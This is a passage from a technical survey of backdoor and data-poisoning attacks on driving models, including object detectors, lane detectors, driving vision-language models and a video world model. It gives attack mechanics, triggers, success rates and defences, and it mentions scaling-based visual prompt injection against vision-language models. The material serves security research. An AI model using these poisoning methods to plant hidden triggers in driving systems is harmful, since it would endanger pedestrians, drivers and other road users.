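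*Phantom* exploits NMS to produce another fault, a misplaced box. Its trigger is one object overlapping another in the image. The attacker adds an extra box beside the victim object in the training annotations and controls which boxes get the highest confidence. Normally the victim's correct box suppresses the extra one. When the trigger object overlaps the victim, the trigger object's box suppresses the correct box, and the extra one remains. A pedestrian in the road could then appear to be standing on the pavement.

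This fault occurred in 78.5–83.1% of attempts on COCO with four recent YOLO models. According to *Phantom*, the attack doesn't work on detectors without NMS, such as DETR, and is highly sensitive to the trigger's size and location. In one outdoor demonstration, the detector classified a person as a pizza when the person overlapped a car in the image. Pedestrians overlap parked cars in almost any street scene, so ordinary test drives would expose that backdoor.

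*AnywhereDoor* (2024) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose which fault the detector will show during the attack, whereas most attackers have to choose it before training.

### When the right answer is still there

Dunnett and colleagues reran several of these attacks for *BadDet+* and found that the usual scores had hidden many failures. Misclassification shows the problem best. Suppose a stop sign has a trigger on it and the detector outputs two boxes (the numbers are invented):

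| Class | Confidence | IoU with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Stop | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The "stop" and "speed limit" boxes both survive non-maximum suppression (NMS) because their classes differ. The sign counts toward the attack success rate whether or not the car stops, because the tester checks only that a "speed limit" box overlaps the sign enough. But the planning software also receives the correct "stop" box. The car stops if the software obeys the more cautious of two conflicting signs, and drives on if it keeps only the more confident class, here "speed limit".

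Dunnett and colleagues also measured the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects whose real class the detector still reports. On COCO with FCOS, a one-stage detector, BadDet's regional misclassification attack had a success rate of 99.45% and a true detection rate of 75.94%. BadDet+ had a similar success rate, 99.28%, but a true detection rate of 2.78%.

Together, the two rates limit how often the wrong class actually replaced the right one. Write $A$ for the attack success rate, $D$ for the true detection rate and $R$ for the share of objects with the wrong class and not the right one. Then

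$$A-D\;\leq\;R\;\leq\;\min(A,\,1-D)$$

The lower limit applies if every object that kept its true class was also assigned the wrong class. For BadDet on FCOS, $R$ lies between 23.5% and 24.1%, about a quarter of the success rate. For BadDet+, $R$ lies between 96.5% and 97.2%.

Disappearance attacks have a different scoring problem. Luo and colleagues judged their attack by how far mAP fell, but duplicate or badly placed boxes can also lower mAP. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images was 3.75, yet just 44% of the triggered objects had disappeared. They found duplicate boxes, and stray boxes near the objects, which they suspect come from training on zero-size boxes. Their repeat may not match the original experiment exactly, since they give the original poisoning rate as 25%, while Luo and colleagues reported 5%.

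The attack's success also depended on trigger size. Cheng and colleagues had trained and tested with triggers of one fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object, the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 62% to 38%. Training with triggers of many sizes eliminated this drop.

They also criticise all earlier attacks for testing only one trigger position, which isn't quite fair to BadDet, because Chan and colleagues also trained and tested with random positions. Their success rates for regional misclassification and disappearance barely changed. But position can matter a great deal on traffic signs. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, deleting the annotations of triggered signs hid 65% of signs from YOLOv5 when the trigger's position was fixed and only 17% when it was random.

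### How BadDet+ removes the right answer

The attacker in *BadDet+* controls the training process, as an outside training company or a publisher of pretrained weights would. This is much more power than BadDet's attacker has. The attacker still adds triggers and edits annotations, but also adds a penalty to the loss. The penalty applies to any predicted box that overlaps a triggered object closely and gives a high score to the object's true class. For one such box it is

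$$-\log\big[1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big],\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $z$ is the model's raw score for the true class and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $z$ is 4 above the threshold, the penalty is about 4.02 and gradient descent pushes the score down with a strength of 0.98. If $z$ is 4 below, both numbers are about 0.018. So the penalty acts strongly on a confident "stop" and almost stops acting once that confidence has gone. Objects without the trigger don't incur it at all.

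The ordinary loss then determines what the detector reports instead. If the attacker has relabelled the sign "speed limit", training raises the score for that class. If the attacker has deleted the sign's box, the detector learns to classify the sign as background. Disappearance is therefore misclassification with background as the target class, so the same penalty works for both attacks.

Editing annotations alone often fails to remove the true class from a detector's output. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each object during training, which spreads the effect of a changed label over all of them, and a single confident "stop" prediction is enough to keep a stop sign's true class in the output. DINO matches only one prediction to each object, so Dunnett and colleagues expect relabelling to work better on it. Their traffic-sign results fit this explanation, but their COCO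 results don't fit it well, because relabelling left the true class in place for 58% of objects with DINO and 45% with Faster R-CNN.

For disappearance, they point to the number of background candidates. A few triggered objects relabelled as background add little to a loss that already contains thousands of background examples per image. The table compares disappearance attacks on COCO. Its last column shows DINO's mAP on clean images, which is 50.4 without a backdoor.

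| Attack | FCOS: objects missed (%) | Faster R-CNN: objects missed (%) | DINO: objects missed (%) | DINO: clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes (Luo and colleagues) | 28.7 | 44.4 | 97.9 | 41.6 |
| Deleted boxes | 35.1 | 39.7 | 97.4 | 38.0 |
| Background triggers (Cheng and colleagues) | 33.4 | 38.2 | 32.2 | 44.1 |
| Background triggers of varied size | 55.2 | 61.9 | 79.9 | 38.5 |
| BadDet+ | 97.0 | 98.5 | 97.6 | 44.4 |

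BadDet+ is the only attack that worked well on all three detectors. It lowered the clean mAP of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by about one point, but DINO's fell from 50.4 to 44.4. A customer who knew DINO's usual score would have good reason to reject the backdoored model, so the attack on DINO arguably fails the first condition for a backdoor, that the model passes the customer's test.

Dunnett and colleagues argue mathematically that the penalty should leave clean predictions almost unchanged. Their argument assumes that the features responding to the trigger are separate from those the model uses for clean images, which may not be true of DINO. But the penalty can't be the only cause of the drop, because DINO's performance drops at least as much under the attacks without it.

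### Results on real signs

Dunnett and colleagues tested plain BadDet-style relabelling on signs with a real blue square. The attack seemed to work well on every detector, but its results on FCOS and Faster R-CNN look much weaker given the true detection rates.

| Detector | Relabelling: wrong class reported (%) | Relabelling: true class still reported (%) | BadDet+: wrong class reported (%) | BadDet+: true class still reported (%) | BadDet+ disappearance: signs missed (%) |
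|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 44.4 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 26.8 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 79.8 | 22.2 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1 | 21.8 | 67.7 | 30.9 | 65.6 |

Relabelling had its highest success rate on Faster R-CNN, but the detector still reported the true class for 99% of the signs, so the wrong class replaced the right one on at most 1% of them. With BadDet+, the range is 63–73%.

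On YOLOv5, plain relabelling beat BadDet+ on both measures. Dunnett and colleagues think this is because YOLOv5's ordinary loss already penalises any probability given to the old class, so BadDet+'s extra penalty adds little and can make training less stable. An attacker who can only change the data could therefore do as well on this detector as one who controls the training.

This result limits their broader conclusion that data poisoning alone is unreliable for detectors. Deleting boxes also hid 97.4% of objects from DINO, but it lowered clean mAP by 12 points. The umbrella attack in *CIS-BA* also succeeded with edited annotations alone. An umbrella covers far more of the image than a small blue square, which may have made the backdoor easier to learn. For a carmaker that trains its own detectors on purchased data, the choice of detector and the size of the trigger may matter as much as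 the attack method.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried to remove their backdoors by fine-tuning the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. The disappearance attack still hid more than 40% of triggered signs in most cases. Heavily compressing images before detection weakened the attacks somewhat, but no setting made a large difference without substantially lowering mAP on clean images.

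## Backdoors in lane detection

A lane detector outputs one curve for each line on the road, and each curve is a list of points in the image. The attacker moves these points in the training annotations, since there is no class to change or box to delete. The model then learns to put the lines in the wrong place when the trigger appears in the image.

### Curves instead of classes

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) carried out the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection. They describe four types of detector. The first decides whether each pixel lies on a line, as in Baidu's Apollo driving software. The second finds the line's position in each row of the image, the third fits a polynomial to the whole line, and the fourth adjusts preset lines. All four learn from the same annotated points, so the attacker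 doesn't need to know which type the developer will train.

In a classifier, honest and poisoned images with the trigger compete over a single answer. A lane line can instead end up partway between the two. Suppose $m$ triggered images have a line that the attacker moved by $d$ pixels, and $c$ triggered images have the correct line. If the loss is the squared distance between predicted and annotated points, the shift $s$ that the model learns is

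$$\min_s\; m(s-d)^2+c\,s^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{m}{m+c}\,d$$

With 100 poisoned images, 25 correctly labeled ones and $d=50$, the line moves by 40 pixels. With 25 poisoned images and 100 correctly labeled ones, it moves by 10, which might do little harm. If the loss is the plain distance rather than its square, the best shift is the median, so the line moves the full 50 pixels in the first case and not at all in the second. A lane backdoor can therefore partly succeed, so researchers need a measure of how well it works.

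### Two traffic cones

In Han and colleagues' study, the attacker is a data vendor or annotation service that can add a small share of altered examples to the training set but has no control over training. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones close together, one upright and one on its side, in a particular position relative to the lane. Cones are ordinary objects on a road, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the common traffic datasets they searched. They therefore had to edit the cones into the training photographs, so an annotator who can't change pixels could not carry out the attack as tested.

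In the version with false annotations, the attacker redraws a lane boundary so that it runs in the wrong direction. A car steered by the backdoored model would then cross the real line and go off the road or towards oncoming traffic.

To measure the effect, Han and colleagues defined the rotation angle. Let $P_s$ be the car's position, $P_g$ the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two true boundaries, and $P_t$ the same midpoint for the predicted boundaries. Then

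$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

is the angle between the direction in which the lane runs and the direction in which the model thinks it runs.

The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 (0.6% to 2.8%) of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public collection of highway scenes. The table gives average rotation angles in degrees for one detector of each design.

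| Detector | Clean model, triggered images | 20 images poisoned, triggered images | 100 images poisoned, triggered images | Backdoored models, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 0.8 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 0.5 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 2.7 |

Averaged over all the poisoning rates, the backdoored models deviated by 18.5 to 25.7 degrees on triggered images. Clean models deviated by only 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the same images, so the cones alone didn't cause the large deviations. Twenty poisoned images worked almost as well as a hundred, except on UltraFast. Poisoning hardly changed the angle on clean images, although PolyLaneNet's share of correctly placed lane points fell from 89.8% to 87.8% with 100 poisoned images.

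TuSimple records lane points as pixel positions, so these are angles in the picture, not on the road. As a rough conversion, suppose the far end of the lane is straight ahead and 400 pixels above the bottom of the image. Rotating the lane by 25 degrees moves that end about 187 pixels sideways. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is an error of about 11 degrees on the road, or 5.6 m at a distance of 30 m, so the car would still aim well outside its lane.

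An average over images also doesn't show how often the attack works. A mean of 25 degrees could come from 25 degrees on every image, or from 50 on half of them and none on the rest. Han and colleagues write that they inspected all the test images and saw the effect on most. Their introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but their appendix describes the conventional attack success rate as very low. They explain that the conventional rate depends on an arbitrary threshold and counts every line in the image, while the attack moves only the lines of the car's own lane. These are fair reasons to prefer the angle, but Han and colleagues could have reported the share of images on which it exceeded, say, 10 degrees.

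### Images that change when they shrink

Anyone who looked at a falsely annotated image would see lines that don't follow the road. Han and colleagues' second version of the attack avoids this problem. The clean-label methods for classifiers don't carry over to lane detection, because they work by disturbing the image's apparent class. The researchers instead exploited the shrinking of each photograph to a fixed size before training, a step that nearly all vision models share.

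*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) showed that an attacker can alter a photograph so that it turns into a different picture when software shrinks it. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why. To compute one pixel of the small image, many scaling functions read only a few pixels of the large one. If the function reads a window $\sigma$ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ in each direction, the share of original pixels that count is at most

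$$r\leq\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^{2}$$

The simplest function copies single pixels, so $\sigma=1$. When it shrinks a frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 320, $\beta=4$ and only one pixel in 16 affects the result. An attacker who changes just those pixels controls what the model receives, while a person looking at the full-size frame sees little more than faint noise.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used image scaling to hide triggers in a classifier's training data, and the backdoor worked as well as with visible triggers. Han and colleagues adapted the idea to lanes. A reviewer checking one of their poisoned images at full size might see a right-hand bend with no cones and a correct annotation. The model trains on the shrunken image, which shows a left-hand bend with the cones but keeps the annotation for the right-hand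 bend. Backdoored models deviated by 21.3 to 34.9 degrees on triggered images, compared with at most 4.3 degrees for clean models.

It is less certain that the altered images would fool a reviewer. Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 people, and most of the images went unnoticed only when the shrinking factor exceeded 5. Han and colleagues' detectors shrink TuSimple frames by factors between 1.6 and 4. Three of them use a scaling function with $\sigma=4$, which can draw on every pixel at those factors, so the attacker has to alter much of the image. The fourth uses a function from Pillow, an image library, and participants in Quiring and colleagues' study always spotted pictures hidden to exploit that function. Two highway scenes resemble each other more than the unrelated photographs in that study, which helps the attacker, but Han and colleagues report no test with human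 reviewers.

This version also requires the attacker to know the scaling function and the model's input size, which is different for each of the four detectors. Han and colleagues answer that only a few scaling functions are in common use and that an attacker could prepare images for each.

### Checking what the model receives

The most direct check is to show reviewers the shrunken image with its annotation drawn on it. Han and colleagues concede that this could expose the poisoned images, but they expect reviewers to see only the originals because developers usually build the shrinking into the training program. A developer could save a sample of the shrunken images with almost no extra work.

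A developer can also change the algorithm that shrinks the images. Area scaling gives every pixel in a block equal weight, so an attacker cannot control the result by changing only a few of them. When Quiring and colleagues attacked it, they had to overwrite so much of each photograph that the original was unrecognisable. Their other remedy is a selective median filter, which replaces each pixel the scaling function reads with the median of its neighbours. It stopped every attack they tried and restored the original classification in at least 99.6% of cases.

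Han and colleagues applied median filtering to one of their own images, and the cones remained. This is again probably because of the small shrinking factor. The filter relies on unaltered neighbouring pixels, and this image had few. But having few unaltered pixels should also make the hidden scene easier for a person to see.

Neither remedy detects tampering with the dataset. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested checks that do. The altered pixels form a regular grid, which leaves peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. A search for these peaks detected every image whose whole content changed when it was shrunk, with no false alarms. It was about 90% accurate when only a small trigger appeared. An attacker who knew about the search could hide the peaks. A second check, which shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares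 it with the original, is harder to evade but missed small triggers. Han and colleagues replace the entire scene, so both checks should work against their attack.

Newer work shows that the weakness persists. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, hid written instructions in images so that four commercial vision-language models could read them only after the images were shrunk. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time under the most aggressive shrinking, 17.68% at 128 pixels square and 6.85% at 224. The images started at 512 pixels square, so the last two rates correspond to shrinking by factors of 4 and 2.3, about the range lane detectors use.

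Area scaling can also erase visible differences between images. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of visibly different images that shrink to exactly the same input, and found that such pairs also exist for a function equivalent to area scaling at whole-number factors. A reviewer of the original could therefore see a detail that never reaches the model. They studied vision-language models, not lane detectors, but the finding is another reason to review the shrunken images.

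### On real vehicles

Han and colleagues tested their backdoored models on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. Both versions of the attack caused the models to detect lanes incorrectly in camera images of real cones, and the clean-annotation version did so at several distances. In one run, the ground vehicle identified a right turn as a left turn, drove out of its lane and hit roadside trees.

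The road tests are stronger evidence than most backdoor studies offer, because the lane detector was steering the vehicle. But the researchers present these tests in pictures and videos and don't say how many runs they made or how many failed. The figures in degrees come from 50 clean test images and copies of those images into which the researchers edited cones as triggers. Zhang and colleagues say that the attack covers only static scenes with fixed viewpoints and environmental conditions.

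The tests also leave out much of what a production car could use to overrule its lane detector. Software that tracks lanes over time could reject a lane that swings 20 degrees between two frames. A stored map would show that the road bends right, and lidar could pick up the kerb or the trees. The experiments don't show how often such checks would have kept the vehicle on the road. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, describes an attack that uses subtle roadside interference against maps that a car builds while driving. If the map and the lane detector depend on the same camera, one attacker may be able to mislead both.

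### Painted mud and city streets

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack, DBALD. It uses an image generator to add mud or a cone to the training photographs so that the trigger blends into the road. Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, the DBALD attacker has to know which detector the developer will train.

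Liao and colleagues also reran earlier attacks on CULane, a much larger dataset that includes busy city streets, and poisoned 10% of the images. Their version of Han and colleagues' attack uses a fixed overlay instead of the original arrangement of cones. The success rates are averages over three goals: removing the lanes, rotating them and shifting them sideways.

| Detector | Clean accuracy, no backdoor (%) | Clean accuracy, Han's attack (%) | Clean accuracy, DBALD (%) | Success, Han's attack (%) | Success, DBALD (%) |
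|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 63.7 | 76.4 |
| ADNet | 85.5 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 63.3 | 66.5 |
| SCNN | 69.8 | 64.4 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
| RESA | 79.0 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 69.1 | 73.4 |

Han and colleagues' attack lowered the detectors' clean accuracy by 2.5 to 7.6 points on city streets, but by at most 1.6 on TuSimple. A developer who knew what score to expect might have rejected some of these models. The finding that the backdoor does not affect clean performance may therefore hold only for simple highway scenes or lower poisoning rates.

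The success rates are harder to interpret. A plain white square in the corner of the image scored 47% to 67% on the same test, and the researchers don't report a clean model's score. Clean detectors also miss lanes in crowded streets, and those misses would count as successes, so DBALD's lead of a few points on three of the detectors may not mean much.

For a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones on four closed roads by day and night, but they did not drive a vehicle with the backdoored model. The attack succeeded on 57% of 100 images, and on 45% to 49% after they added artificial rain, blur or obstructions.

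### Defences without a target class

Many backdoor scanners search, class by class, for a small pattern that makes the model output that class. Others blend a suspicious image with clean ones and check whether the predicted class stays the same. Neither works directly on a lane detector, which has no single class to test. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about all models with continuous outputs, since the attacker's target could be any of infinitely many values. It proposes a scanner, DRMGuard, that reconstructs the trigger from patterns in the model's outputs and internal features. The paper reports consistent results on two tasks, but a lane detector outputs several curves at once, so DRMGuard would need to be tested separately on lane detection.

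General-purpose defences have done poorly. Han and colleagues pruned the least active neurons from one layer of a backdoored SCNN, up to 400 of 1,024. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 77.7% on clean images and from 70.5% to 63.4% on triggered images, where a successful defence would have raised it. Liao and colleagues cut DBALD's success rate from 74% to 16% by pruning, but clean accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. Fine-tuning on clean data for 50 passes lowered the success rate only to 64%.

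They found no detector designed for lane backdoors, so they tried three tools for spotting manipulated images. The best one flagged 59% of the CULane images with Zhang and colleagues' mud but under 3% of DBALD's. The tools were only a little over 90% accurate on untouched images, so the detection rate for DBALD may be no higher than the false alarm rate. A vision-language model prompted to look for anomalies detected 6% of the painted cones and 3% of the painted mud.

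All of these tests look for the trigger or try to repair the model. None compares the annotations with the road, although the false lines are the most obvious sign of the attack in DBALD and in Han and colleagues' first version. A developer could run a separately trained lane detector on the purchased images and have a reviewer check those where its output differs greatly from the annotations. This would also flag honest mistakes and hard scenes, and a second detector trained on data from the same supplier might share the backdoor. For the clean-annotation version, the comparison would have to use the shrunken images.

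## Backdoors in driving models that use language or predict video

When a planner works from separate items such as boxes and lane lines, a backdoor usually corrupts only some of them. Some newer systems give the planner broader information. A vision-language model uses camera images to answer a written question in words, for example by advising the car to slow down for a pedestrian. A video world model predicts the next frames from the last few, and the planner works from that prediction.

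Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, describe how developers combine language models with ordinary driving software. The language model makes high-level decisions in complicated scenes, such as merging into congested traffic. A conventional planner, which runs at a much higher frequency, turns each decision into control signals. Systems built on a world model have two learned parts:

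$$H=F_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_m),\qquad \hat A=G_\phi(H,c)$$

The world model $F_\theta$ turns the recent frames $x_1,\dots,x_m$ into $H$, an internal representation of what is about to happen. The action module $G_\phi$ combines $H$ with a route command $c$ and outputs $\hat A$, the points the car should drive through.

Both designs help an attacker. Developers usually fine-tune a large pretrained model on a small set of driving examples, so a few thousand poisoned examples can make up a large share of the set. In a world-model system, the action module gets all its information about the road from $H$, so a fault in $H$ can affect every point of the planned path. Software also can't check $H$ against the radar, because no other sensor measures the numbers in it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) adds that developers use world models to generate artificial training data. One poisoned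 world model could therefore corrupt other models whose developers never handled the original poisoned examples.

### Balloons and footballs

Ni and colleagues' attack, BadVLMDriver, showed early on that everyday objects could trigger a backdoor in a driving vision-language model. The attacker supplies the finished model and so controls its training. Ni and colleagues took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and used image-editing software to add a trigger object to each. A language model then rewrote the driving advice for each image to recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

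The researchers trained the model on each edited image alongside the original image and its normal answer. When they left out the originals, the model gave the dangerous advice for 96–100% of images with no trigger. If every training example recommends sudden acceleration, the model can fit them all by always recommending it, without learning to recognise a balloon. Using one fixed sentence for the dangerous advice caused a similar problem, with false activation rates of 35–83%.

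The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, the more vulnerable of the two models tested, on another 1,000 nuScenes images. The researchers edited the triggers into these images as well.

| Trigger | Braking: success (%) | Braking: false activation (%) | Acceleration: success (%) | Acceleration: false activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 3.7 | 87.6 | 1.6 |
| Balloon | 80.4 | 0.3 | 89.5 | 1.1 |
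| Football | 70.5 | 1.1 | 65.2 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 1.9 | 70.1 | 1.8 |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 0.9 | 57.8 | 2.1 |

They also collected 150 real photographs, some their own and some from the internet: 100 of people with balloons, 25 of traffic cones and 25 of footballs. The model recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of the balloon photographs. The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles. So a backdoor trained entirely on edited images can respond to real objects, at least in single photographs.

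False activations would be hard to hide on the road, even at these low rates. If a car asked for advice every ten seconds, a rate of 1.1% would produce about four recommendations an hour to accelerate suddenly with no balloon in sight. The errors would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring images resemble each other, but test drivers would still notice them within days. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the backdoored models lost at most 0.4 points on two general tests that involve answering questions about pictures.

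Fine-tuning on 3,000 clean images from the rear camera reduced the football attack's success rate to about zero. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes about as much work as fine-tuning a clean model, but a carmaker with a test fleet could easily do it. More seriously, later attackers have learned to design backdoors to withstand fine-tuning.

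### Slow answers and foreign-language questions

A backdoor can also do harm by making a language model answer too slowly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections to 10% of the images in a set of driving questions and answers. For those images, they put a long irrelevant passage, such as a funny story, before the correct answer. The two models they trained produced the passage for 0% to 46% of triggered images, depending on the reflected object and the passage.

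In one of the attacker's more successful cases, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. Only 28% of those answers contained the passage, so if it accounts for all the extra words, each affected answer was about 186 words longer. At an assumed 30 words a second, the extra words would delay the answer by about six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 80 m. However, a car whose conventional planner keeps running could still brake for an obstacle.

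Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined two triggers: graffiti that an image generator painted on walls in the scene, and a switch in the question's language, for example from English to Chinese. They attacked two small models that answer questions about images from six cameras, and also tested each trigger separately. The success rates below are averages over poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%.

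| Trigger | Smaller model (%) | Larger model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and language switch | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| Language switch only | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Graffiti only | 30.0 | 11.7 |

The language switch accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, and on the larger model the attack was more successful without the graffiti. Driving software would normally prompt the model in one fixed language. Someone who paints a wall can't change that, although a passenger who talks to the car might, so the last row is the relevant one for an attack through the camera. All the success rates for individual settings are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 triggered test examples. A perfect score on so few is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

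Wang, Liang and colleagues also conclude that their backdoor improves the model's ordinary answers. Scores rose on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, but fell for both models on two other text measures, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. Most of the rival backdoors also raised BLEU, and none of these measures tests whether the advice is safe.

### The vanishing rider

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks VaViM, a video world model, and measures the effect on VaVAM, the action module that uses VaViM's representation. The attacker can add poisoned video to VaViM's fine-tuning data but can't alter VaVAM or its training data.

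Each training example is a window of eight frames, and VaViM learns to predict the last four from the first four. The attacker edits an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames, adjusting the rider's size and position so that the approach looks natural. The last four frames stay as the camera recorded them, with no rider. Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss for predicting video:

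$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{last four frames}}\log P_\theta(q_i\mid q_{<i})$$

Here each $q_i$ is a token that encodes a small piece of a frame, and the model predicts it from all the tokens before it. In every poisoned window, the best prediction after a yellow rider is a road without one, so VaViM learns to predict that the rider will disappear. It also learns from ordinary windows that other road users persist as they should.

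The developer then freezes VaViM's weights and trains VaVAM on unaltered recordings of human driving. VaVAM correctly learns to keep driving when the representation indicates a clear road and to give way when it indicates a rider. When the yellow rider appears on the road, VaViM's representation indicates a clear road, so VaVAM plans to keep driving.

The later frames of a video serve as the annotation for the earlier ones, so reviewers have no false annotation to find. But a reviewer who played a poisoned clip would see a rider vanish in the middle of the road. Tracking software could search for such disappearances automatically, though it would raise some false alarms when riders pass behind vans.

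The researchers poisoned 2.5% or 5% of the windows and tested the models on clips with the rider in all four observed frames. They counted a forecast as corrupted if no rider appeared in any of the four predicted frames, and an action as unsafe if the planned path continued forward when the car should have given way. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Model | Rider erased (%) | Unsafe action (%) | Both (%) | Unsafe when rider erased (%) | Unsafe when rider still visible (%) |
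|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 66 | 6 |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 | 81 | 100 |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 93 | 55 |

The unpoisoned model also lost the rider in almost one in five clips, so the backdoor accounts for about 74 of the 86 points in the last row's "both" column.

The last column fits less well with the researchers' explanation that VaVAM drives on because VaViM has erased the rider. With 2.5% poisoning, the action was unsafe in every clip where the predicted frames still showed the rider. There were few such clips, but the unpoisoned model almost always responded safely in these cases. The poisoning may have damaged the representation in ways that don't appear in the predicted frames. If so, a monitor that looked for missing riders in those frames would miss some of the dangerous cases.

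The number of test clips is also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists 28 attack validation windows for the 5% setting, but a rate of 92.5% is impossible with 28 windows. Nearly all the rates in the table fit a sample of 80. If the sample was 80, the true rate of erasure could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%.

Shuai and colleagues then tested the 5% model separately on a rider in blue and a yellow bicycle. The rider vanished and the action was unsafe in 24.6% of clips; the same happened with the bicycle in 31.4%. They take this as evidence that the backdoor is specific to the yellow rider, and the backdoor does respond to that rider far more often. But a car that ignored a quarter of ordinary delivery riders would be dangerous without any attacker, and a developer who tested the model on cyclists could find the fault without knowing the trigger.

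The poisoned models scored slightly better than the unpoisoned one on clean video, in both picture quality and the accuracy of the planned path, so they would have come out ahead in the standard checks. All the riders, in training and in testing, were edited into nuScenes recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a real rider.

### Recorded drives and closed loops

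These driving experiments all used recorded data, in what researchers call an open-loop test. The model receives a recorded image and gives its answer, and the test moves on to the next image whatever the answer was. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the action, and what the camera sees next depends on it. If $x_t$ is the scene at step $t$ and $a_t$ the model's action, the next scene is

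$$x_{t+1}=x_{t+1}^{\text{recorded}}\quad\text{(open loop)},\qquad x_{t+1}=S(x_t,a_t)\quad\text{(closed loop)}$$

where $S$ is a simulator or the real world. Suppose a backdoored model plans to drive on towards a rider 20 m away. In a closed loop, the rider soon fills more of the image and may stop working as a trigger, so the car could still brake. Alternatively, a small early swerve could put the car somewhere no human driver in the training data had been, where the model performs worse. An open-loop success rate can therefore overstate the danger or understate it.

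According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving models and found no significant correlation between a model's distance from the human driver's path in recordings and its driving score in simulation. A newer open-loop score that checks for collisions and progress predicted the simulation score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. *BadDreamer* found that the backdoor leaves normal driving intact, but it measured this by distance from the recorded path, the weaker of the two open-loop scores.

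Researchers could run these attacks in simulation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes, as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) introduces one for vision-language driving models. Ni and colleagues, Wang, Liang and colleagues, and Shuai and colleagues did not use a closed-loop test. The existing closed-loop results come from other kinds of system, such as the reinforcement-learning agents that Chen and colleagues attacked using the movements of other cars.

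*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a test on a real vehicle controlled by code that a language model had written. The attacker poisoned the examples in the language model's prompt but did not alter any camera model. The vehicle hit a row of boxes in eight of ten runs with an A4-sized visual trigger and stopped in time in every run without it. The vehicle's camera software recognised the trigger in only eight of the ten runs, which probably explains the two failed attacks.

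For world models, the closest closed-loop evidence comes from simulated robots. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who only publishes a world model's weights. The user then trains a controller, or runs a planner, that tries out actions inside the world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Making the trigger produce a false picture of the scene isn't enough, because the attacker doesn't know which action the user's software would then choose. The researchers therefore also changed the world model's predictions so that the attacker's action seemed best once the trigger appeared, and the user's software then chose it.

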